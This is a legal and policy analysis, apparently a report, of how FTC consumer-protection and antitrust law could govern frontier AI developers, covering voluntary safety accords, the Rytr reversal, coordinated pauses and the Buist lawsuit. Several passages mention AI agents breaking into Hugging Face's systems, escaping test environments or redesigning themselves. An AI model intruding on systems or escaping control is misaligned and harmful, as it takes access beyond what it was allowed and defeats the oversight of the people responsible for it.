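How probable an injury must be before the FTC may act on it is unclear, and for the largest risks this decides the case.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000, far more than most dangerous products cause. An agency that multiplies the probability by the harm would call this a very serious injury, but one that reads "likely" in its ordinary sense would have to accept that there is a 99 percent chance the accident won't happen.

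The FTC has favoured multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. Its 1980 policy on unfairness treats a significant risk of concrete harm as substantial injury. In 1984 the FTC applied this policy to International Harvester, whose petrol tractors could spray burning fuel on the driver if someone opened the fuel cap while the engine was hot. About a dozen serious accidents, one of them fatal, had happened on roughly 1.3 million tractors over several decades, a rate of fewer than one per 100,000. The FTC held that failing to warn farmers properly was unfair because the injuries were severe and a warning was cheap.

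Courts may not accept this for a harm that has never happened. In the LabMD case, the FTC argued that a low probability of injury could be enough if the possible injury was large, but in 2016 the Eleventh Circuit doubted that "likely" could reasonably mean that. Courts have since stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, so the FTC's reading would carry less weight now. The tractor case also rested on accidents that investigators could count, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe are mostly expert judgement. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has put the chance of AI causing human extinction above 10 percent, but even that would not make extinction likely in the ordinary sense. His estimate also concerned AI in general, whereas the FTC would have to prove its case about one company's model.

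Bullock and colleagues report the view of commentators that section 5 would be an "awkward tool" for national security risks such as weapons development, which the FTC has not traditionally handled. That seems right for a case openly about catastrophe, but after the incidents of 2026 the FTC could credibly argue instead that a company with poor containment is likely to have another ordinary intrusion, with stolen data and repair bills. Measures against ordinary intrusions, such as proper isolation and monitoring, would also reduce the chance of a much worse one. This approach would not address a model that stays securely inside the company and redesigns itself, which is the danger Dario Amodei wants Congress to deal with.

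### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Companies can also bring themselves under consumer protection law by making promises. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the September accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. However, a company that tells the public it follows the accord must be telling the truth.

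In July 2023, seven companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration. Four days later, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) explained how the FTC could enforce them. Officials from each company had affirmed the commitments publicly at the White House, and some companies had repeated or expanded on them on their websites. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its promises to consumers, whether it made them in a contract, a blog post or a public forum.

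There are good precedents for acting against companies that falsely claim to follow voluntary rules. Under the former Safe Harbor programme, American companies could volunteer to follow privacy principles when they handled Europeans' data. The FTC brought cases against many companies that falsely claimed to comply, and settled with 14 of them in 2014. It has also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own codes.

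Specific promises are easier to enforce than vague ones. If a signatory of the September accord advertised that an outside auditor was checking its models when it had not hired one, the FTC would have a simple case. The accord also calls for "robust internal controls", as quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The FTC would find it much harder to prove that a company's controls were not robust. It could argue that the company had created a false overall impression, as it has done with vague privacy policies, but courts have rarely tested that argument.

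The FTC would also need to prove what happened inside the company. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, claims in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that all seven companies failed to live up to the 2023 commitments. The scoring by Jennifer Wang and colleagues cannot settle this claim, because it covered only public disclosures.

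Deception law also cannot strengthen a company's promises. It can stop a company from lying about its safeguards, but the company still chooses them. A developer can promise very little, or openly withdraw a promise before it stops complying. Anthropic publicly loosened its commitment to hold back development, which makes it difficult to claim that its later conduct was deceptive.

### Why silence may be safer

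Suppose two developers both skip a round of testing that one had publicly promised and the other had never mentioned. Customers face the same danger from both, but only the first developer has clearly deceived them. That makes it easier to sue, even though it was the one that tried to set a standard.

The FTC accepts that not every omission is deceptive, "even if providing the information would benefit consumers". An omission usually becomes deceptive when it turns something else the company said into a half-truth, or defeats a reasonable expectation about the product. In the tractor case, the agency found that International Harvester's silence about the fuel hazard was not deceptive, because the hazard was so rare that the tractors were still reasonably fit for use. The agency ruled against the company under the unfairness test instead.

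So a developer that says nothing is not fully protected, but the agency has to meet the harder test. A sensible lawyer would tell a developer to promise less, or to promise only to "aim" at something, as the companies did over the accord's board meetings.

Compulsory disclosure can stop developers from avoiding deception claims by saying nothing. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish information about their safety practices, and an agency can then compare the published account with what they did. EPIC argues that failing to comply with state AI laws is more likely to be deceptive than complying with them. Customers also press developers to make statements about their products. A bank choosing an AI agent will want written assurances about security and will probably not buy from a developer that refuses to give any. That pressure is weaker for internal models, which have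 no buyers.

### The FTC's broad view of implied promises

In July 2026 the FTC proposed treating AI companies' advertising as a promise of the best output that technology and resources allow. The agency claimed that developers have led consumers to expect this. Under the policy, a company that secretly steered its model towards some other aim would be deceiving consumers. The FTC's examples of such aims included "equity" and correcting historical injustices.

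Sayyed, a lawyer at TechFreedom, accepts that undisclosed steering can be deceptive but thinks the FTC has assumed what it should have to prove. Its evidence included slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which he considers puffery. It also relied on a finding that consumers accept AI answers unchecked more than 90 percent of the time. He replies that this shows people rely on the answers but doesn't show what they believe about how companies train the models. They may well expect a model to balance accuracy against safety and legality, as the FTC partly conceded.

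Sayyed's criticism matters for guardrails because a model that refuses a dangerous request also puts another aim ahead of the user's, and the user may not know why. The FTC proposed to exempt limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. Sayyed thinks these exemptions are sensible policy but says that deception law does not provide for them. If he is right, a safety measure that a developer keeps secret, perhaps to stop attackers from getting around it, is lawful partly because the current FTC approves of it, and other commissioners could choose different exemptions.

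The proposal is narrower than some of its language suggests. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the proposal's legal analysis covers only what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. A developer could avoid liability by describing its aims honestly. The International Center for Law & Economics complained that the proposal was too vague to be useful and that the First Amendment would limit its enforcement.

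The FTC also asserted that section 5 overrides state laws that would require a company to deceive consumers, with Colorado's AI law as a main target, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. EPIC called this an attempt to scare companies out of obeying state law. Sayyed argues that the two laws do not conflict, because a company can follow the state law and tell its customers that it does.

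### Rytr and liability for what users do

All of this concerns a company's own statements and products, but many of the dangers of frontier AI come from customers who misuse it. The leading FTC decision on customer misuse involves a small company that sold a writing assistant.

Rytr's service could write emails and articles, and it could also write customer reviews until the FTC intervened. In September 2024 the agency, then under Khan, filed a complaint about the review tool as one of a group of five AI cases. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fakes. The complaint also alleged that the tool generated reviews containing specific details the user had not supplied, and that these reviews would almost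 certainly be false if the user posted them.

The FTC claimed that Rytr had given others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, and that offering the tool was also unfair. The first claim rests on an old theory that a company supplying a tool for deception shares the blame. Rytr settled, and an order of 16 December 2024 banned it from selling any service for generating reviews. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, dissented.

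A year later Ferguson was chair. On 22 December 2025 he and Mark Meador, the only commissioners named on the new order, cancelled the Rytr order. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the FTC's first action under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had told the agency to review orders that burden AI innovation.

In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC recognised three situations in which a supplier may be liable for giving others the means to deceive, and found that Rytr fitted none of them:

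- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material. Rytr had not written any itself, and the complaint did not identify a single false review that a customer had used.
- The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's tool had an honest use, because a real customer could edit its first draft of a review.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break the law. The complaint showed that some users generated huge numbers of reviews, but not that Rytr knew they were posting fakes, or that anyone had posted them.

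The FTC concluded that the unfairness claim also failed, because the complaint had not shown that injury was likely and had dismissed the tool's benefits. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that, under the same theory, anyone who makes pencils, paper or printers would be liable.

The reversal attracted little published criticism, but the case for the original order is stronger than the pencil comparison suggests, because a pencil does not invent the details of a review. Under the FTC's own policy on deception, a practice can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead, even if nobody has been fooled, so the demand for proof of published reviews seems strict. Under the Neovi decision, which the new order does not discuss, a product with honest users can still be unfair if the company makes fraud easy and ignores the signs of it. And since Rytr agreed to the cancellation, nobody in the proceeding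 had a reason to defend the ban.

However, investigators in Neovi could point to real victims and large losses, but the Rytr complaint identified neither. The FTC was probably right that it had not proved enough to justify banning the service. It could have replaced the ban with a requirement that the tool use only details supplied by the user, which would have addressed the invented facts while preserving honest uses. Instead it adopted reasoning that will help much larger companies. The law firm Parker Poe reads the decision as ruling out cases that depend mainly on speculative misuse by customers, and Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* predicts that companies will quote the decision's language about legitimate uses when negotiating with the FTC.

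A frontier model has far more legitimate uses than a review generator, so the FTC could hardly call one inherently deceptive. A developer's knowledge is now the most promising basis for a case. Unlike a pencil maker, a developer monitors its service for abuse and can often see what an account is doing. If a developer's own system flagged an account that was writing thousands of fraudulent letters, and the company kept serving it, the present FTC's reasoning would still allow a claim. This also gives companies a reason to monitor less. The "reason to know" standard reduces that incentive but does not remove it, since a company that avoids looking at obvious signs may still be liable.

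The Rytr reasoning matters less when an agent acts on its own. Nobody who used the price-comparing agent meant to commit a crime, so the developer can't blame a customer's misuse. The FTC would still demand solid evidence of injury and be ready to count a tool's benefits broadly. Holland & Knight (2026) describe the agency as retreating from limits on what AI products can do while it continues to pursue false claims about them. On that approach, the contradicted safety claim is the case this FTC is most likely to bring. But the Rytr order records only how two commissioners read the statute. No court has endorsed their reading, and a later commission could abandon it as quickly as they abandoned the previous reading.

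## How competition law treats racing and agreements to slow down

Consumer protection cases concern what one developer did to the public, while competition law governs how rivals behave toward each other. A developer that waits for another round of tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. An enforcer could use competition law to sue a developer whose haste pushes others to take less care over safety, but it could also sue developers who agree to stop racing.

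### Keppel and the candy lottery

The 1934 decision that Lina Khan cited on X was *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.* Keppel made cheap candy in Pennsylvania and sold it to small shops, many of them near schools, in assortments that worked as lotteries. In one assortment, 120 pieces cost a cent each, and four had a cent hidden in the wrapper, which made them free. In another, each piece cost one, two or three cents, and the wrapper hid the price until the child had chosen. The candy was smaller or worse than ordinary candy, but children preferred it because they liked the gamble.

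Some manufacturers refused to sell lottery candy because they thought it wrong to teach children to gamble, and they lost business. Others disliked the practice but took it up to keep their customers. The FTC ordered Keppel to stop, and the Supreme Court upheld the order even though Keppel's rivals were free to sell the candy too. Justice Harlan Stone wrote that a method of competition can be unfair if it makes rivals lose business unless they "descend to a practice" that they feel strongly bound not to adopt, even when the practice is not a crime.

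Similarly, a frontier AI developer that releases an agent without checking whether it stays within its limits can take customers from rivals that are still checking, which gives those rivals a reason to check less. According to a complaint summarised in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), executives of the three companies signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

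Still, the FTC would have trouble turning this into a case. A race is a condition of the market, but the agency would have to identify something a particular company did. In Keppel it could point to a specific package of candy. It could also rely on a long tradition of laws against gambling, whereas experts disagree on how much testing a model needs. Keppel's customers were children who could not protect themselves, but many buyers of AI agents are businesses with their own engineers.

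It is also unclear who would be the victim. Every frontier developer puts pressure on the others, so a company complaining about a rival's early release may have recently done the same. An order against only one developer would send its customers to the others.

### Later limits on unfair methods of competition

The Supreme Court revisited *Keppel* in 1972, in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson*. The company sold trading stamps, which shops gave to customers to collect and exchange for goods, and it had tried to shut down businesses that let people swap one brand of stamp for another. The Court confirmed that the FTC may consider public values beyond those in the antitrust laws, which supports Khan's argument. But the FTC lost because it had defended its order only on antitrust grounds and had not explained why the conduct was otherwise unfair. In a case about racing, the agency would therefore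 need to set out its theory of unfairness from the start.

A 1984 appeals court decision, known as Ethyl, is a bigger obstacle. Four companies sold lead compounds that refiners added to petrol. The FTC objected to several of their practices, such as giving customers early notice of price rises, because these helped the sellers match each other's prices without an agreement. The Second Circuit threw out the FTC's order against the practices. It held that when companies act independently, the FTC must show that they had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked a legitimate business reason of their own.

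Customer demand gives a developer an obvious business reason to release a model quickly. The FTC could reply that Ethyl concerned practices that put no pressure on anybody, that only one appeals court decided it, and that Keppel remains a Supreme Court precedent. That reply might work against a developer that knew its agent broke into other people's systems and released it anyway to beat a competitor. Hacking is a crime, so a court would not have to invent a moral standard. But in such a case the FTC could more easily bring an ordinary claim of unfairness to consumers.

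In a November 2022 policy statement, the FTC under Khan drew on Keppel to interpret its powers broadly. It said it would ask whether conduct was coercive, exploitative, collusive or similarly objectionable, and whether it tended to harm competitive conditions. The more objectionable the conduct, the less evidence of harm the agency would need. Christine Wilson, the only Republican commissioner at the time, dissented.

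The Republicans who took over in 2025 did not withdraw the statement straight away. In September 2025 the FTC under Andrew Ferguson used the ban on unfair methods of competition against Gateway Services, a pet cremation company whose contracts stopped workers from joining rivals. So the present agency also accepts that the ban covers conduct the other antitrust statutes do not. But a policy statement does not bind a court, a new majority can drop it with a vote, and judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. To win a case about racing, the FTC would have to rely on the old court decisions.

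### Why a pause can look like a cartel

The law on agreements to slow down is much more developed, and it is mostly unfavorable to them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show first that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then argue that the agreement is justified by a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can respond that they could have achieved that benefit in a less harmful way. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

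Price-fixing is the best-known example, and an agreement to limit output comes under the same rule because it also raises prices. If every oil company agrees to pump less, the price of oil goes up even if the companies never discuss prices. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause would look much the same, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back models they would otherwise build and sell.

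Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examines a scheme designed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and look for a remedy, and work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

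- **Each developer decides for itself.** This raises little concern, because section 1 requires an agreement. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was lawful on this view, provided that it was OpenAI's own decision.
- **Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor.** The auditor runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
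- **The developers sign an agreement with one another.** A court might condemn this automatically as a limit on output.

A pause is more likely to hold if each company can check that the others have stopped and if cheating has consequences. But a prosecutor would use those same terms to prove that an agreement existed.

A safety motive may not make an agreement to slow down legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession. An argument by developers that competition makes AI dangerous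 would be much like the engineers' argument. Developers might reply that the engineers' clients could at least inspect a bridge, while an AI disaster could hurt millions of people who were never customers.

Developers may have a better defence. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to automatically condemn a college sports association's limits on televised games, because teams cannot play in a league without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck the limits down. Developers could argue that a common safety test enlarges the market because customers will not buy agents they do not trust. Courts know this kind of argument from other product standards. It works well for a shared test that any company can take and pass, but much less well for an agreement not to build a better model before a set date.

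Courts also have reason to doubt companies that slow down together, because an agreement on the pace of technology can delay safeguards as well as dangers. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, and they settled without a trial.

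Most safety cooperation does not limit output. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) lists joint testing, sharing incident reports, exchanging methods and pooling computing power. The agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges about cybersecurity threats were unlikely to break antitrust law, which is good support for Zephyr Teachout's view that developers can already share safety information. The legal risk begins when companies move from discussing how an agent escaped to discussing when each plans to release its next model.

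Even so, Felstead argues that uncertainty discourages companies from doing things they could probably defend. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already on sale, possibly because access to unreleased ones would have attracted regulators' attention. The fear is understandable, since serious violations can lead to prison and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

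An older promise in OpenAI's charter could cause similar trouble. OpenAI has promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project" if a careful rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A company may decide on its own to stop competing, but it can hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting deal could breach section 1.

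### Buist v. Anthropic

The first test of how competition law treats agreements to slow AI development may be a lawsuit filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. Four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their models. The four users want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers.

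The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what executives wrote in public. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the pace of progress. The same day Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay. Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint cites no leaked documents or confidential witnesses, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

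Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs in such cases to allege facts that suggest a real agreement, not just that several companies behaved alike. The Buist plaintiffs can respond by citing *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). In that case, a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to insist on minimum ticket prices. The distributors largely complied. The Court held that they had conspired, because each knew that the others had received the invitation and that the plan would work only if they all took part.

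Amodei's essay was certainly an invitation, but it is less clear what the others accepted. The distributors knew exactly what price to insist on, whereas "pace the frontier" specifies no release date, spending limit or level of capability. Agreeing with a rival's opinion on social media is not in itself a contract. The weeks of private discussion could matter more to the case than the public posts, because the companies might have settled details there. The plaintiffs do not yet know what anyone said in those discussions.

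The plaintiffs will also have to prove a loss. Subscription prices did not rise, so they argue that customers are paying the same price for a product that will improve more slowly than it would have under competition. As an invented example, suppose faster progress would have made a subscription worth $2 a month more. Over six months, ten million subscribers would lose $120 million in value, and the companies could owe $360 million once damages are tripled. The real figure would be extremely hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the models that the companies would otherwise have built. Levine reports that the plaintiffs concede the alleged agreement had not yet affected any released product when they sued.

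Later events are mixed evidence on whether the companies agreed to limit output. OpenAI paused some training two days after the suit began and withheld a model, and Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks. Each company gave its own safety reasons. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which does not fit well with such an agreement.

According to Levine, as of 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies but none had responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court had scheduled its first case conference for 23 December 2026. It had not certified a class.

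The plaintiffs' most troubling tactic is using Amodei's request for permission as evidence against the companies. He wrote in his essay that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat that request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption as proof of intent. Companies may lobby the government together without breaking antitrust law, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to that. But if asking whether something is legal becomes evidence of guilt, lawyers will advise developers not to ask. The lawyers will have less sympathy for a company that asks and then goes ahead without an answer.

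Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead attorney, told the Associated Press that AI could escape human control if "private self-serving agreements" determine how safe it is (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). He objects to who decides how safe AI should be, which is close to Khan's objection to self-regulation.

### The request for an exemption

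Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In business, a moat is anything that protects an established company from new competitors.

Ferguson had made a similar point at Georgetown University on 15 September, saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. In his view, the regulations would keep out new competitors and the exemption would let existing ones cooperate. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

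The combination Ferguson described would be dangerous. Five companies that face no new entrants and may legally discuss their release dates could slow down for safety or simply to save money, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. But his argument is weaker against a waiver that covers only talks about, for instance, how agents escape from test environments. Size thresholds would also reduce the regulatory burden on new entrants.

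People on both sides of politics share his suspicion. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who often criticises technology companies, said there is "no world" in which he would grant the exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation altogether. From the other side, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed a structure for safety talks instead.

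The administration's position is a little awkward because Trump hosted the signing of the September accord, in which several of the same companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. A White House ceremony gives them no legal protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval could not make it legal. Meetings about auditors and monitoring are probably lawful anyway, but developers would be unwise to rely on the president's support to discuss a pause there.

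### What the government could offer instead

The government has several ways to make lawful cooperation easier, and they differ mainly in whether they would stop a lawsuit like Buist.

| Option | What it would do | Would it stop private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan | No |
| Collaboration guidelines | Both federal agencies explain how they judge cooperation between rivals | No, though judges may find them persuasive |
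| Government-led talks | Officials convene the companies and supervise what they discuss | Only if a statute provides a defence |
| Statutory exemption | Congress makes defined kinds of cooperation lawful | Yes, within its terms |
| Legal duty to stop | Congress requires every developer to pause when a model crosses a threshold | Mostly, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A business review letter suits a precise proposal. The companies describe their plan, and the Justice Department investigates it and says in the letter whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. The process is usually slow, but early in the COVID-19 pandemic the agencies promised answers within seven days, and medical suppliers got quick clearance to work together on protective equipment. A letter about joint tests of unreleased models could come as fast if the administration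 wanted it. The developers would also have to disclose their plan, which is useful in itself.

Guidelines would help more companies at once. The two agencies published some in 2000, including "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to do harm, but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents wanted protection for safety work, as Felstead reports. New guidelines could make clear that companies may share incident reports but not release dates.

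Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 already provides an antitrust defence for government-led talks. It lets the president's officials arrange voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and protects the companies from antitrust claims when they follow an approved agreement. The attorney general must first consult the chair of the FTC and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Officials attend the meetings and keep records. The government used this procedure for medical supplies in 2020. It would suit a short pause after a serious incident better than a permanent forum, and it would still require an administration that wanted a slowdown.

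Felstead suggests two models for new legislation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research is judged under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow such agreements when they respond to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting the sharing of information about cyber threats from antitrust law. Congress could extend this exemption to information about dangerous behaviour by AI models.

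In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked antitrust experts to choose between these approaches. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would help. One expert said industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety, and that accepting one such tradeoff would invite many others. A third wanted regulation in advance instead, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the experts, so their views may not represent those of the profession.

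The experts' preference for guidance makes sense for joint testing and incident reports, but not for a pause. Guidelines cannot protect a company from lawsuits by subscribers or state attorneys general, and a developer is unlikely to stop its most profitable work if doing so could make it liable for triple damages. If a pause is ever needed, the public also has good reason to want an official to set its terms. That favours a legal duty over an exemption, since a duty would also bind companies that refuse to join. Amodei's November plan for legislation also moves in this direction.

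### Cloud partnerships, hiring deals and chip supply

Much of the industry is already connected through partnerships that do not depend on an agreement about pace. In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies received a share of the developers' revenue or equity, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to limit what the developers did with other firms. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. Some partners could also see sensitive technical and business information. The staff worried that the partnerships could make it hard for developers to switch clouds and for start-ups to get computing power, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

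These ties matter for safety as well as for prices. Google supplies computers to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. If Anthropic slows down, Google loses as an investor and a supplier but gains as a rival. A developer that has promised to buy a large amount of computing power may also find it expensive to pause, which gives it a strong reason to keep using that power. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft, while Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them.

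Hiring deals raise a different problem because they can avoid merger notification. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before most large mergers and then wait, usually for 30 days. This duty applies when a company buys shares or assets, but generally not when it hires another firm's staff and pays for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, even if little of the firm is left afterwards.

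In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the employees of Inflection, which had been building frontier models, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August for a reported $2.7 billion. The agencies can still challenge such a deal as an anticompetitive acquisition, but they may learn of it from the news, after the engineers have already changed employers.

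Inflection was one of the seven companies that made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight months later, Microsoft had hired most of the people who could carry out Inflection's commitments. Microsoft had made the same commitments, so probably little was lost. But a hiring deal could just as easily move a research team from a careful developer to a careless one, and agencies reviewing the deal as a merger would not consider that difference unless it affected competition.

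The supply of chips is more concentrated than the market for models. Felstead writes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a near monopoly in advanced chips, as does the Dutch company ASML in the machines that make them. Felstead also mentions reports that the Justice Department is investigating Nvidia. More suppliers would probably make computing cheaper and let more companies train frontier models. But a single supplier would make a pause easier to enforce, because developers cannot train large models without chips and the supplier knows who bought them. A monopoly case could lower prices but make a future safety rule harder to enforce, though such cases take years.

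### Whether more competition makes AI safer

People who think competition helps point out that customers can leave a developer whose product behaves badly only if they have an alternative. Rivals also have a reason to find and publicise one another's failures, and a government that depends on a single developer will hesitate to punish it. The example of the 1960s carmakers supports this view, as does Ferguson and Hawley's fear that a small group of companies with permission to cooperate would protect its profits first.

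Others argue that competition rewards speed. Felstead quotes an OpenAI researcher who resigned in 2024 and warned that even if one company wants to be careful, "others can still cut corners to catch up". In Stuart Armstrong and colleagues' formal model of a race, adding teams can increase the danger. Some analysts also think the market for frontier models may be a natural monopoly, meaning that one company could serve it more cheaply than several because training costs so much. If so, a fierce race might still end with one winner, after every company has taken the risks.

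The two sides are partly talking about different harms. More competition should reduce failures that customers notice, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. But when the harm falls on outsiders, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, another competitor mainly adds pressure to hurry. The number of companies may matter less than whether each has to pay for the damage it does to outsiders.

American airlines offer some evidence that an industry can have both competition and safety. In 1978 Congress stopped controlling fares and routes, and many people feared that airlines would cut maintenance to save money. Price competition became intense, yet the rate of fatal accidents kept falling over the following decades. Congress had left safety rules with the Federal Aviation Administration, so an airline could not undercut its rivals by openly skipping inspections. The comparison makes AI look easier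 to regulate than it is, because engineers in 1978 already knew a great deal about why aircraft crash. But it suggests that competition and a compulsory minimum standard can work together. Antitrust agencies can protect only competition, because they have no power to write a testing standard for every developer.

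## What the Federal Trade Commission can do, from subpoena to final order

The FTC could get closer to a testing standard with its consumer protection powers than with its antitrust powers. It would normally gather evidence on one company, accuse it of breaking section 5 of the FTC Act, and seek an order setting out what the company must do from then on. The agency is still gathering evidence on OpenAI and Anthropic. The later stages give it more power, but they are slower and the agency can lose.

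### Studies under section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with consumer chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025), the agency wanted to know how the companies checked that their chatbots were safe as companions and how they limited children's use of them. The companies had 45 days from service to reply, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

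Collecting the answers takes less time than turning them into a report. The staff study of cloud partnerships in AI took a year from the first orders to the report. An earlier study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024. Even a one-year study of frontier models would describe models that developers had already replaced.

Still, a 6(b) study would be the best tool for comparing developers' safety records. Outsiders cannot compare them now because developers choose which incidents to publish. In a 6(b) order, the FTC could define an incident, pick a period and ask every developer for its count. The FTC generally needs approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more companies, but there are too few frontier developers for that to be a problem.

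An FTC study cannot make a company change anything, but the FTC may use the company's answers in a later case. The fine for ignoring an order to answer the study's questions is less than $700 a day, so the FTC's main leverage is that a court can order the company to answer.

### Civil investigative demands and the 2026 investigation

When the FTC suspects a violation, it uses a civil investigative demand, which is much like a subpoena, to compel documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit.

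The FTC opened its current investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation began before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. That combination suggests a deception case, in which the FTC would compare a company's claims to buyers with its own incident files.

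OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic described the FTC's demand to the company. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that this demand also covers data protection and product safety.

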